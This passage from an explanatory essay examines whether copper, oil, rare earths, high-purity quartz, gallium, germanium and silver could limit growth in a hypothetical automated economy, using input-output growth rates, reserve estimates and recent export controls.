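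### Input-output tables and the Von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that aluminium smelters need for each dollar of aluminium. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, credits the method to the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed it in the 1930s and later used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

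The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, now called the Von Neumann growth rate. At that rate every industry grows in step, and for each good,

yearly output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × amount in use as equipment

The Von Neumann growth rate is the largest g that satisfies this equation for every good at once. Suppose machines are the only good, and 100 of them produce the equivalent of 110 machines a year. Production uses up 20 of these, and 11 replace machines that have worn out. The other 79 add to the stock, so g is 0.79 a year.

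In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) did this for the United States with tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors, plus two new ones for robots and data centres. In the central case, robot bodies cost $30,000 each, factories run day and night except for maintenance, and the growth rate is 0.788 a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles in 0.693/0.788 years, or just under 11 months. In a coarser comparison with free labour and factories running at today's hours, the growth rate was 0.54 a year for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France.

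Davidson and Hadshar had reached a similar figure by two simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). US manufacturing produces goods worth about half its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to about one year. Their second method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months. The need to quickly build new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper mental labour brings it back to about one. They call the paper a rough research note.

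All these figures describe what machinery could do if labour were no constraint. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection also applies to Binder's result for copper, which is an estimate of how much the metal would slow an automated economy if one existed.

### What poorer ore costs

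As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates the effect on mining equipment in three steps.

Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy twice as large needs another 800 million. Geologists' curves for the amount of copper in deposits of each grade show that by the time miners have extracted 1,600 million tonnes in all, they will be working ore with about 0.37% copper. Binder also assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of copper is inversely proportional to the grade, as the extraction ratio is, so when the grade falls from 0.5% to 0.37%, each tonne takes about 1.4 times as much equipment.

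The table gives the results for several metals at three sizes of economy.

| Metal | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The third step is an approximation. Smelting costs do not depend on the ore grade, because smelters receive a concentrate of standard quality, so the total cost rises more slowly than in the table. Mining and milling costs rise faster, because poor ore also has to be ground more finely.

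### Why the loss is small

Suppose mines hold a share s of all the economy's equipment, and worse ore multiplies the equipment they need by m. Producing the same output then takes 1 + s(m − 1) times as much equipment in total, so growth falls to

g/(1 + s(m − 1))

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, two of them in mines, and builds 78.8 more a year, a growth rate of 0.788 a year. If the mines needed three times as many machines, the economy would need 98 + 6 = 104 machines for the same output. Its growth rate would fall by 4%, to 78.8/104 = 0.758 a year. The growth rate would halve only if the mines needed 51 times as many machines.

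Copper's real share is much smaller than 2%. Binder recalculated the growth rate with different multipliers, and the results for copper, nickel, lead and zinc together fit the formula almost exactly if s is 0.26%.

| Equipment needed for extraction | Growth rate, copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Growth rate, oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 0.786 | 0.730 |
| 5 times | 0.780 | 0.582 |
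| 10 times | 0.770 | 0.410 |
| 20 times | 0.751 | 0.233 |

Binder expects these four metals to need two to three times as much mining equipment over the first several doublings, and iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by eight days. Copper and the other three metals account for only about 0.004 of that reduction. Building delays slow growth far more. With average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, and with fuel and ore harder to obtain, the growth rate falls to 0.59 a year.

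The calculation includes the extra equipment that mines need for poorer ore, but not the extra energy they use per tonne of metal. In Chile, average copper grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%. The true loss is therefore somewhat larger, but probably still modest because mining is such a small part of the economy.

An automated economy differs from plankton mainly in that it can increase its own supply of scarce inputs. When copper runs short, it can use more of its machines for mining, which makes it more like the bacteria that dissolve cerium oxide. The lunar factory could also dig more, but average lunar soil contains about 1/350 as much copper as today's ore, so this would have taken up most of the factory's work.

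### How many doublings the copper allows

Building more mines can raise copper output only while there is ore left to mine. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, puts world mine output at 23 million tonnes a year. Reserves, the part of known deposits that miners could profitably extract now, total 980 million tonnes. All known deposits held 1,500 million tonnes of unmined copper in 2015, and geologists estimated that undiscovered deposits held another 3,500 million.

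Copper reserves would last 43 years if yearly output stayed constant. For a replicator, it is more useful to know how many times the economy can double before the copper runs out, which can be calculated from the ratio of the stock to the 800 million tonnes already in use. The next table applies the logarithm formula for a fixed stock. The column without recycling assumes that 4% of the copper in use wears out each year and is lost, while the economy grows at a rate of 0.788. The last column assumes that all copper is recycled and that new equipment needs a quarter as much copper as today's.

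| Copper still in the ground | Million tonnes | Doublings with full recycling | Doublings without recycling | Doublings with a quarter of the copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| All known deposits | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Known and undiscovered | 5,000 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

At Binder's central rate, even the 5,000 million tonnes would last about two and a half years once the whole economy starts doubling. Binder estimates that an economy five times larger would need 3,200 million tonnes of new copper, more than twice the amount in known deposits. One ten times larger would need 7,200 million tonnes, more than the Survey's estimate for all deposits, discovered or not. Copper-bearing nodules on the Pacific floor would add only about 230 million tonnes.

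Recycling makes little difference in the table because when an economy doubles every 11 months, nearly all its copper is too new to have worn out. In an economy growing at 3% a year, the same 4% loss would more than double the new copper needed, and the 5,000 million tonnes would allow 1.9 doublings instead of 2.9. Once growth ends, an economy with no mines can stay the same size if it recycles everything, but shrinks by 4% a year if it recycles nothing. Much copper is still not recycled. According to Flanagan, the United States recovered 160,000 tonnes from discarded products in 2025, about 7% of the copper it consumed.

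The figure of 800 million tonnes in use is too high, since some mined copper must by now be in landfills. If only half of that copper is still in use, the economy contains less copper for its size, and with full recycling the stocks in the table allow 0.6 to 0.9 more doublings than if all of it were in use.

Ordinary crustal rock holds much more copper than the ores do. It is only about 0.006% copper, but the top kilometre of the world's land contains roughly 24 trillion tonnes, or 15 doublings' worth. This copper is harder to extract because single atoms of it sit inside the crystals of common minerals, and a plant has to break down the whole rock chemically to free them. In ores, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rest of the rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that little copper exists at concentrations between those of ores and ordinary rock.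 Binder places the boundary between the two at about 0.1% copper, below which extraction takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

If equipment costs rose as steeply, and the economy still used as much copper, nickel, lead and zinc as before, the formula with s at 0.26% gives growth of 0.63 a year at the low end and 0.22 at the high end. The economy would double every one to three years. This estimate applies the formula far outside the range Binder tested and ignores the extra energy, but it suggests that exhausting the ores would slow an automated economy rather than stop it.

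Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to set the final limit. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. Dividing 5,000 million tonnes of copper among that many robots would give each one 50 grams for its motors, its wiring and its share of every factory and power line. Copper would therefore run short long before sunlight did, unless the robots were made with almost no copper.

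### Replacing copper with aluminium

Aluminium is plentiful and already carries most of the power in overhead lines. An aluminium wire conducts 61% as well as a copper wire of the same thickness, so it needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to match it. Aluminium has about a third of copper's density, so the thicker wire still weighs half as much. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so replacing a tonne of copper in cables takes half a tonne of aluminium and about 7.5 megawatt-hours. By Binder's figures, motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger and heavier for the same output.

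These penalties are much smaller than the penalty for using Kovar wires in Ellery's lunar machines. Suppose motors and transformers made up 5% of an economy's equipment and all of them cost 1.3 times as much. The formula for mines applies here too, and growth would fall from 0.788 to 0.776 a year.

Flanagan lists other substitutes for copper, including optical fibre for telephone and data lines, plastic for water pipes, and titanium and steel for heat exchangers. In the United States, 42% of copper goes into buildings, where there is often room for thicker wires and pipes. Replacing copper is harder in small motors and crowded electronics, where the extra volume may not fit. The quarter assumed in the table is therefore a guess, but each halving of the copper needed adds nearly one doubling if the stock is large.

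### Opening a mine takes longer than a doubling

The stock of ore would matter only if mines could extract it fast enough. For the whole economy to grow at 0.788 a year, it would initially have to add about 630 million tonnes of copper a year, 27 times what mines now produce. If mine output stayed at 23 million tonnes a year, the copper in use would grow linearly and take 35 years to double.

A new copper mine takes about 17 years from discovery to production, according to *Acid test* (2026), a mining.com report on the latest forecasts by the International Energy Agency. Exploration, studies and permits take up most of that time, and construction takes about three years. Critics of rapid-growth forecasts argue that construction time alone rules out annual doubling, because the economy would grow eightfold while a mine was being built.

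The usual reply is to start eight times as many mines. The growth formula can show how much this slows growth. If mining equipment has to be in place L years before it produces anything, an economy growing at rate g needs e^(gL) times as much of it, and this factor replaces m in the formula. With s at 0.26%, growth settles at 0.77 a year if the delay is three years, and at 0.36 if it is the full 17 years, a doubling time of just under two years. The 17-year result overstates the slowdown, because exploration and permits tie up little equipment. An economy that is already growing steadily can therefore keep growing quickly despite a long delay.

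That result assumes that mines begun 17 years ago are now opening on the right scale, but they are not. When an automated industry first appears, it will have the mines that people planned for an ordinary economy, and adding machinery will not open new ones until someone has found the deposits.

If the self-copying industry starts small, it has some time before copper limits its growth. Suppose it begins with 1% of the copper in use, or 8 million tonnes. At first it needs 6.3 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of mine output. After two doublings, it needs more than all the mines produce. It could then buy scrap, and if it took all the copper in the world's existing buildings and machines, it could grow a hundredfold in a little under six years. In practice it would have to stop long before that, because people would still need the copper in their power lines. New mines would have to open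 within a few years, which is possible only if surveys and permits become much faster.

Binder's study of the transition suggests that growth would be slower in the early years anyway. The present economy has too few machine tools and power plants to grow rapidly, and Binder finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. That gives mines more time, though still much less than 17 years.

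### The supply gap and the acid shortage

Mines are forecast to produce too little copper even for ordinary growth. Demand for base metals has recently grown by about 1% a year, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), but copper consumption rose 3.7% in 2025, to almost 28 million tonnes. Under current policies, the IEA expects operating and planned mines to produce 25% less copper in 2035 than the world will need from mines. A year earlier it forecast a 30% shortfall, and the gap has narrowed mainly because of new projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia.

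This gap comes from comparing expected demand with a list of projects. It doesn't predict that a quarter of the demand will go unmet, because high prices can add projects, increase recycling and push buyers towards aluminium. But adding projects has been hard. *Acid test* reports that ore grades have fallen 40% since 1991, the cost of expanding existing mines has risen 65% since 2020, and only 5% of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were found in the last ten. The last figure casts particular doubt on any calculation that relies on 3,500 million tonnes of undiscovered copper.

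In 2026 the limiting input for some copper mines was sulfuric acid rather than ore. More than 15% of new copper comes from plants that use the acid to dissolve the metal out of ore. Half of the sulfur traded by sea passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The conflict in the Middle East closed the strait in February, and China stopped exporting sulfuric acid in May. Some producers had only 30 to 60 days of sulfur or acid left. Copper prices, which had first passed $12,000 a tonne in December 2025, rose above $14,000.

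This acid would appear in an input-output table as a tiny purchase by a tiny industry, but the mines that depend on it cannot easily replace it within a year or two. An input can therefore hold up growth in the short run even if it makes up a small share of total cost. Sulfur is common, so new acid plants could remove this rate limit.

### Oil and chips

Oil would run short before copper, because an economy burns most of its oil instead of keeping it. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's equipment and buildings would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Two doublings would use up nearly all the oil there is. Natural gas would last for about three doublings and coal for many more, but burning that much coal would do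 severe damage to the climate.

The alternative is to run everything on electricity. At the costs expected for 2030, growth falls to 0.50 a year on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with four-hour batteries, so the economy would double in about a year and a half. But four hours of storage will not keep a factory running through the night, and more batteries would slow growth further. Electrification also needs more cable, motors and transformers. Easing the oil shortage this way would therefore raise demand for copper above Binder's estimates, which assume that copper use grows only in proportion to the economy. Similarly, algae that save iron by using plastocyanin need more copper.

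The most advanced computer chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year, with delivery times of 12 to 18 months, and argues that AI engineers could not speed this up much because ASML's specialised suppliers have limits of their own. The essay assumes that robots have not yet replaced manual workers, so it describes an earlier stage than Binder's calculation does.

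Binder, posting as djbinder, answers a similar objection by pointing out that chip production is a small fraction of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long delivery times. He also concedes that the model could miss a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. This is a real weakness, because an input-output table treats everything in a sector as one product, as if a dollar spent on machinery could buy a lathe or part of a lithography machine equally well. Copper has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the tables combine it with nickel, lead and zinc.

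Machines may also remain unable to do some work. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. The same arithmetic applies to a factory with 95% closure and a fixed supply of vitamin parts. After those 4.3 doublings, the economy grows only as fast as people can join the remaining task or engineers can automate it.

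### Fixed recipes and flexible ones

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine, and three common ones lead to very different conclusions about copper. Let K be the amount of machinery and M the amount of copper. Suppose both start at 1 and copper initially accounts for 1% of costs.

With fixed proportions, output is min(K, M). This is the law of the minimum, and economists name it after Leontief. At the other extreme is the Cobb-Douglas function, K^0.99 × M^0.01, in which machinery can always make up for missing copper. An intermediate function allows some substitution, but less and less as copper becomes scarcer:

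output = 1/(0.99/K + 0.01/M)

The table shows what happens if machinery increases while the amount of copper stays fixed.

| Machinery | Output, fixed proportions | Output, intermediate | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Copper's share of costs, intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 95 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 91 | 933 | 91% |

In the intermediate case, output can never exceed 100. Copper rises from 1% of costs to nearly all of them, because the more machinery there is, the more an extra tonne of copper is worth. Critics mean this when they call raw materials complements of machinery and predict that their prices will soar. It is also their best answer to the argument that mining is only about 1% of output, because that share describes an economy in which copper is still easy to get.

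Binder's input-output model uses fixed proportions throughout, as the critics do. It still gives fast growth because M can grow, since the economy builds mines along with everything else and spends more on them as the ore gets worse. The two sides disagree more about how quickly the copper supply can grow than about how much copper a machine needs. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate also depends on the assumption that the supply can grow, because it values output at today's prices, which reflect today's cheap ore.

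Whether copper limits growth depends on the period considered. Over a year or two, a factory designed for copper wire needs copper wire, and the supply comes from existing mines. Both the proportions and the supply are then roughly fixed, so the critics are right to expect high prices and slower growth. Over ten or twenty years, both can change as designers switch to aluminium and miners open new deposits. Price alone is unlikely to stop the economy in the meantime. Copper makes up 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA, so a tripling of the copper price would make them 20 to 30% more expensive.

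In a 1976 article in *Science*, "The Age of Substitutability", H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg, scientists in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked what could replace each element that industry uses once its rich ores were gone. They concluded that a society with abundant energy could live mainly on iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement, wood and plastics, with little loss in its standard of living. They made exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements that crops need, and fossil fuels.

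Two of the three exceptions are phosphorus and trace elements, which crops need, as all known organisms do. An economy of machines grows no crops, so for its own growth it would face only the third, the loss of fossil fuels, which electricity can replace as a source of energy. Copper was not among the exceptions. But Goeller and Weinberg expected the switch to substitutes to take many decades, and an economy that doubled every year would have to make it within a few years of starting to grow.

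## Rare earths, silver and dopants

Copper goes into machines by the kilogram, but motors, chips and solar cells also need other elements by the gram or less. Any of these could become the limiting input. Accessible rock may hold too little of the element, which sets a stock limit. Or the element may be plentiful but have too few refineries, which sets a rate limit until someone builds more.

The table gives round figures for how common the elements in this section are in the Earth's crust. Published estimates for some of them differ by a factor of two or three.

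| Element | Parts per million of the crust | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 60 | Its own ores |
| Neodymium | 40 | Mixed rare-earth ores |
| Gallium | 19 | By-product of aluminium |
| Dysprosium | 5 | Clays in southern China and Myanmar |
| Germanium | 1.5 | By-product of zinc, and coal ash |
| Silver | 0.075 | Mostly a by-product of other metals |
| Gold | 0.004 | Its own ores |

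### What rare earths do in a magnet

The strongest permanent magnets are an alloy of iron, boron and neodymium, one of the rare earths. Iron provides most of the magnetism, and the neodymium keeps it pointing in one direction. Heat weakens this effect, so manufacturers replace some of the neodymium in magnets for hot motors with dysprosium, another rare earth. These magnets contain about 30% neodymium and 2 to 4% dysprosium.

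Rare-earth magnets make motors small and light for their power. The drive motor of an electric car contains roughly 1 to 2 kilograms of them. Estimates for a humanoid robot, which has a motor in nearly every joint, range from about 1 to 4 kilograms.

A billion robots with 3 kilograms of magnets each would need about 900,000 tonnes of neodymium. World reserves of rare earths exceed 90 million tonnes, and neodymium makes up roughly 15% of the rare earths in a typical ore, so the reserves hold more than ten times what the robots would need. Magnet production is a tighter limit. The world makes roughly 250,000 tonnes of magnets a year, so a billion robots would take twelve years' output.

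Dysprosium is harder to obtain than neodymium. The crust holds about 8 grams of neodymium for each gram of dysprosium, close to the ratio in magnets for motors that run hot, but most ores contain proportionally less dysprosium. At Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, the largest rare-earth mine, the ratio is about 185 to 1. A tonne of rare earths from there contains enough neodymium for about 600 kilograms of magnets, but only one kilogram of dysprosium, enough for 33 kilograms of magnets that are 3% dysprosium. Dysprosium is therefore the limiting input, since the neodymium would be enough for almost twenty times as many magnets.

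Most dysprosium therefore comes from clays richer in it. Binder estimates that if demand for magnets grew five- to tenfold, miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium, and store or discard much of the rest.

Separating rare earths from one another takes more equipment than mining them. They are so alike chemically that a refinery has to pass them through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates them only slightly. The bacteria from the volcanic mudpot can use any of four rare earths, but a magnet maker needs particular ones. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

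### The export restrictions of 2010 and 2025

China has twice restricted exports abruptly, cutting buyers off from refineries that were still running. In July 2010 it reduced its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. That autumn, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain, shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months, though China denied ordering an embargo. By mid-2011 neodymium oxide cost more than $300 a kilogram outside China, up from about $20 in 2009. Dysprosium oxide rose from about $115 to over $2,000.

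Buyers adapted faster than miners. Glass polishers and oil refiners used less cerium and lanthanum. Magnet makers increasingly placed dysprosium only at the edges of the tiny crystals in a magnet, where it is most effective. Exporters did not use up their quota for 2011, and by the end of 2012 both prices had fallen by more than two-thirds. Mountain Pass, a Californian mine, was only then returning to production after its owner had spent heavily to revive it. The owner went bankrupt in 2015. China ended the quotas that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. In 2016 Honda began selling a hybrid car whose motor magnets contained neither dysprosium nor terbium, a similar rare earth.

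In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May, three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago assembly plant for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. Elon Musk said the controls had also affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

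The price of dysprosium roughly tripled in Europe within a month, to about $850 a kilogram, but changed little inside China. This gap shows that licences were scarce, while the metal itself was no scarcer than before. Exports recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June and 5,600 in July, near the level of a year earlier.

China announced much broader export controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, the Ministry of Commerce extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The suspended rules cover five more rare earths, some refining technology and some battery materials. According to Global Rift, the licensing requirements of April 2025 remain in force, so exporters still need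 case-by-case approval for dysprosium and terbium.

Factories stopped within weeks of the 2025 controls, but replacing the Chinese supply takes years. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. In July the US Department of Defense agreed to help MP Materials, which now runs Mountain Pass, expand its magnet production to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new factory due to start in 2028. At 3 kilograms of magnets per robot, that would be enough for about 3 million robots a year.

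### Motors without magnets

Most factory motors already contain no rare earths. An induction motor uses a changing magnetic field to create currents in metal bars in its rotor, the part that turns, and these currents make the rotor magnetic. A wound-rotor motor uses a coil supplied with electricity instead of permanent magnets, and BMW and Renault sell electric cars with this type of motor. A reluctance motor has a shaped steel rotor that turns to line up with the magnetic field.

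A large motor loses only a little efficiency without rare-earth magnets. A good car motor with these magnets turns about 95% of its electricity into motion at its best, and an induction motor, which has none, typically 90 to 93%. The induction motor is also heavier, and a car that uses one needs a slightly larger battery to travel as far. A motor with a wound rotor eases the shortage of rare earths but increases demand for copper.

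Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, are another option. They store about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume as neodymium magnets, but engineers can partly make up for this by redesigning the motor. The Japanese firm Proterial designed a ferrite car motor of about 100 kilowatts that was roughly 30% heavier than one with neodymium magnets.

If motors made up 2% of an automated economy's equipment and all of them cost 30% more to build, growth would fall from 0.788 to 0.783 a year by the formula for mines. The penalty is larger for a humanoid robot, because the shoulder motor has to lift the elbow and wrist motors, and extra weight in each joint adds to the load on the joints that carry it. A designer who could not get magnets might do better with wheeled machines or fixed arms.

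### How little phosphorus a solar cell needs

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly because each atom uses its four outer electrons to bond with its neighbours. A phosphorus atom has five, and the spare one can carry current. A boron atom has three, which leaves a gap that other electrons can move into. Manufacturers add these elements, called dopants, to control where and how well the silicon conducts. A solar cell has one region with spare electrons and another with gaps, and the boundary between them separates the charges that sunlight frees.

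A realistic dose for the body of a solar cell is one phosphorus atom for every five million silicon atoms. At this dose, 200,000 tonnes of silicon (7.1 billion moles) needs 1,420 moles of phosphorus, or 44 kilograms.

Figures in TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* imply that manufacturers now use about 1.8 grams of silicon per watt, so the 200,000 tonnes would be enough for roughly 110 gigawatts of cells. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts in 2025, which took about 1.3 million tonnes of silicon and, at the same dose, 280 kilograms of phosphorus.

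The surface layers contain far more dopant. In TOPCon cells, now the most common type, the front has a thin layer doped with boron. The solar industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), gives the layer's usual electrical resistance, which implies an estimated 200 trillion boron atoms per square centimetre. The back has a silicon film very heavily doped with phosphorus. The table assumes that this film is 100 nanometres thick and that a square metre of cell produces 250 watts.

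| Part of the cell | Dopant | Assumed dose | Needed for 706 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Phosphorus | 1 atom in 5 million | 280 kg |
| Front layer | Boron | 200 trillion atoms per cm² | 100 kg |
| Back film | Phosphorus | 1 atom in 170 | 4,400 kg |

Phosphorus, which limits algae in many lakes, is very unlikely to limit solar cell production. The back film needs about 16 times as much phosphorus as the rest of the cell, but the total is still under 5 tonnes. Even if cell factories wasted 99% of their phosphorus, they would need less than 500 tonnes. Miners extract about 30 million tonnes a year, mostly for fertilizer.

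### Purity as a scarce input

Dopants work only if the silicon contains far fewer impurity atoms than dopant atoms. Ordinary smelted silicon is about 99% pure, so it has about 50,000 impurity atoms for each phosphorus atom that a solar-cell maker adds. Today's solar cells need silicon with at most about one impurity atom in a hundred million, and chips need even purer silicon.

Factories usually purify silicon by turning it into a liquid compound with chlorine, distilling the liquid, and breaking the compound down on hot rods to recover the silicon. This takes roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or about 60 terawatt-hours for the cells shipped in 2025, which is 0.2% of the world's electricity. A solar panel takes about a month to generate the energy used to purify its silicon, so the energy needed for purification would not slow a growing economy much.

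The next step can contaminate the silicon again. To grow a crystal, the manufacturer melts the silicon at over 1,400°C in a crucible made of quartz, a form of silicon dioxide. The melt slowly dissolves the crucible's inner wall, and any impurities in the quartz pass into the crystal. Silicon and oxygen are the two most common elements in the crust, but very few deposits contain quartz pure enough for this wall. Estimates of how much of this quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, range from about 70 to 90%.

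In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, and both companies that mine quartz there stopped work. One of them, Sibelco, was shipping again by 10 October. No general chip shortage followed, largely because crucible makers had stocks. The closure was too short to show how well the industry could manage without these mines.

Manufacturers can use less quartz by refilling the same crucible to draw several crystals from it, as most growers already do, according to ITRPV. They can also make pure quartz from a purified silicon compound, much as optical fibre makers do, although it costs more than mined quartz. Pure quartz can therefore be produced with equipment and energy, and a good natural deposit mainly saves the cost of making it. An automated economy could build the equipment, but it would need enough quartz in stock to last until the new plants opened.

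The lunar factory would face the same difficulty, because it would have to purify its own silicon or import it along with the dopants.

### Gallium and germanium

In some chips the scarcer element is a main ingredient. Gallium makes up 48% by weight of gallium arsenide, which phones use in radio amplifiers, and 83% of gallium nitride, which is common in compact chargers. The nitride is often only a thin film on silicon, but a gallium arsenide wafer is made of the compound throughout. Germanium is used in infrared lenses, the cores of optical fibres and the solar cells of satellites.

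Gallium is almost a third as common in the crust as copper, but it rarely forms ores of its own. Refineries that make alumina, the raw material for aluminium, can recover it from bauxite, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. The 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year hold more than 22,000 tonnes of gallium. World production in 2024 was about 760 tonnes, nearly all of it in China, so producers recovered only about 3% of the gallium in the bauxite mined.

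The US Geological Survey has estimated that less than 10% of the gallium in bauxite is recoverable. Better recovery could therefore raise output about threefold. After that, gallium output would grow only as fast as aluminium output, unless producers found another source. This would restrict an automated economy less, because it would be doubling its aluminium output anyway and might use aluminium to replace copper. Germanium depends similarly on zinc, but it is also much scarcer, at 1.5 parts per million.

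China began to require export licences for both metals in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Three days before that date, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 but kept the ban on sales to military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

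Other materials can replace gallium in some devices. Silicon carbide, made from two common elements, competes with gallium nitride in high-voltage power electronics. Silicon also works in many radio amplifiers, although it generally wastes more power at high frequencies.

### Silver in solar cells

Silver is itself scarce, about 800 times rarer than copper in the crust. It conducts electricity better than any other metal, and most solar cell makers print it onto their cells in thin lines that collect the current.

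Around 2000, solar cells used about 170 milligrams of silver per watt, Li Zhenguo, the founder of the Chinese manufacturer LONGi, said at a product launch described in a sponsored Yicai article, *告别“白银焦虑”，重构产业逻辑* (2026). The first commercial TOPCon cells, in 2019, needed more than 25 milligrams per watt, and by the end of 2024 the figure was 9 (Chou, in *From Volatility to Value*). ITRPV gives a slightly higher figure of about 10 in 2025 and forecasts 6.3 within ten years.

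The table shows how much silver 1,000 gigawatts of cells would need at each level. Mines produced about 26,300 tonnes in 2025. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, believes manufacturers must use 2 milligrams or less to produce cells sustainably on this scale.

| Type of cell | Silver per watt | Silver for 1,000 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cell, about 2000 | 170 mg | 170,000 tonnes |
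| TOPCon, 2019 | over 25 mg | over 25,000 tonnes |
| TOPCon, 2025 | 10 mg | 10,000 tonnes |
| TOPCon, expected in ten years | 6.3 mg | 6,300 tonnes |
| Target for very large production | 2 mg | 2,000 tonnes |

Cutting silver use from 170 milligrams per watt to 10 allows the same amount of silver to cover 17 times as many watts, or about four doublings of production. The solar industry took 25 years to make that cut, but an economy doubling every 11 months would need it in less than four years.

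Mines respond slowly when silver becomes expensive. Only 28% of mined silver comes from mines whose main product is silver, according to the LBMA's *Silver Supply and Demand in the Crosshairs of Record Prices*, and the rest is a by-product of mining lead, zinc, copper or gold. In 2025 the average price rose 42% and mine output rose 3%. The price passed $121 an ounce in late January 2026, about three times the 2025 average, but the Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) forecast no increase in mine output in 2026.

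Solar manufacturers responded much more. ITRPV calculates that, at the June 2026 silver price, the silver in a cell cost about 2.5 US cents per watt, while a whole panel had sold for about 9 cents per watt in 2025. The industry's silver use fell 6% in 2025, to about 5,800 tonnes, and forecasters expected a further 19% fall in 2026 (pv magazine's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026)). Panel shipments were steady in 2025, so the saving came from using less silver in each panel.

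ITRPV calculates that solar cells used 7,244 tonnes of silver in 2025, or 21% of the world's supply including recycling, while the World Silver Survey puts the share at 17%. Both found that solar used less silver than in 2024. An earlier Fraunhofer ISE presentation cited a forecast that solar's share would rise from about 23% in 2024 to between 29 and 41% by 2030. By November 2026 the price of silver had dropped to about $49 an ounce (Christensen, 2026, *Silver market remains resilient despite price volatility and weakening industrial demand*), which weakens the incentive to cut silver use further.

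### The move to copper contacts

Copper conducts almost as well as silver and costs far less, but it oxidises, and its atoms can spread into the silicon, where they trap charges that would otherwise become current. Manufacturers first reduced these problems by using pastes of silver-coated copper particles. These pastes were in use by 2025, mainly in heterojunction cells, which do not need high-temperature firing.

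In April 2026 Fraunhofer ISE announced that it had cut the silver in a TOPCon cell to 1.1 milligrams per watt, from the usual 10 to 12, by plating the cell with layers of nickel, copper and silver (PV Tech, *Fraunhofer scientists reduce TOPCon silver consumption ‘by factor of 10’*, 2026). In September, *Georgia Tech researchers use copper paste in TOPCon solar cells* (Casey, 2026) reported efficiencies of up to 24.3% with a copper paste.

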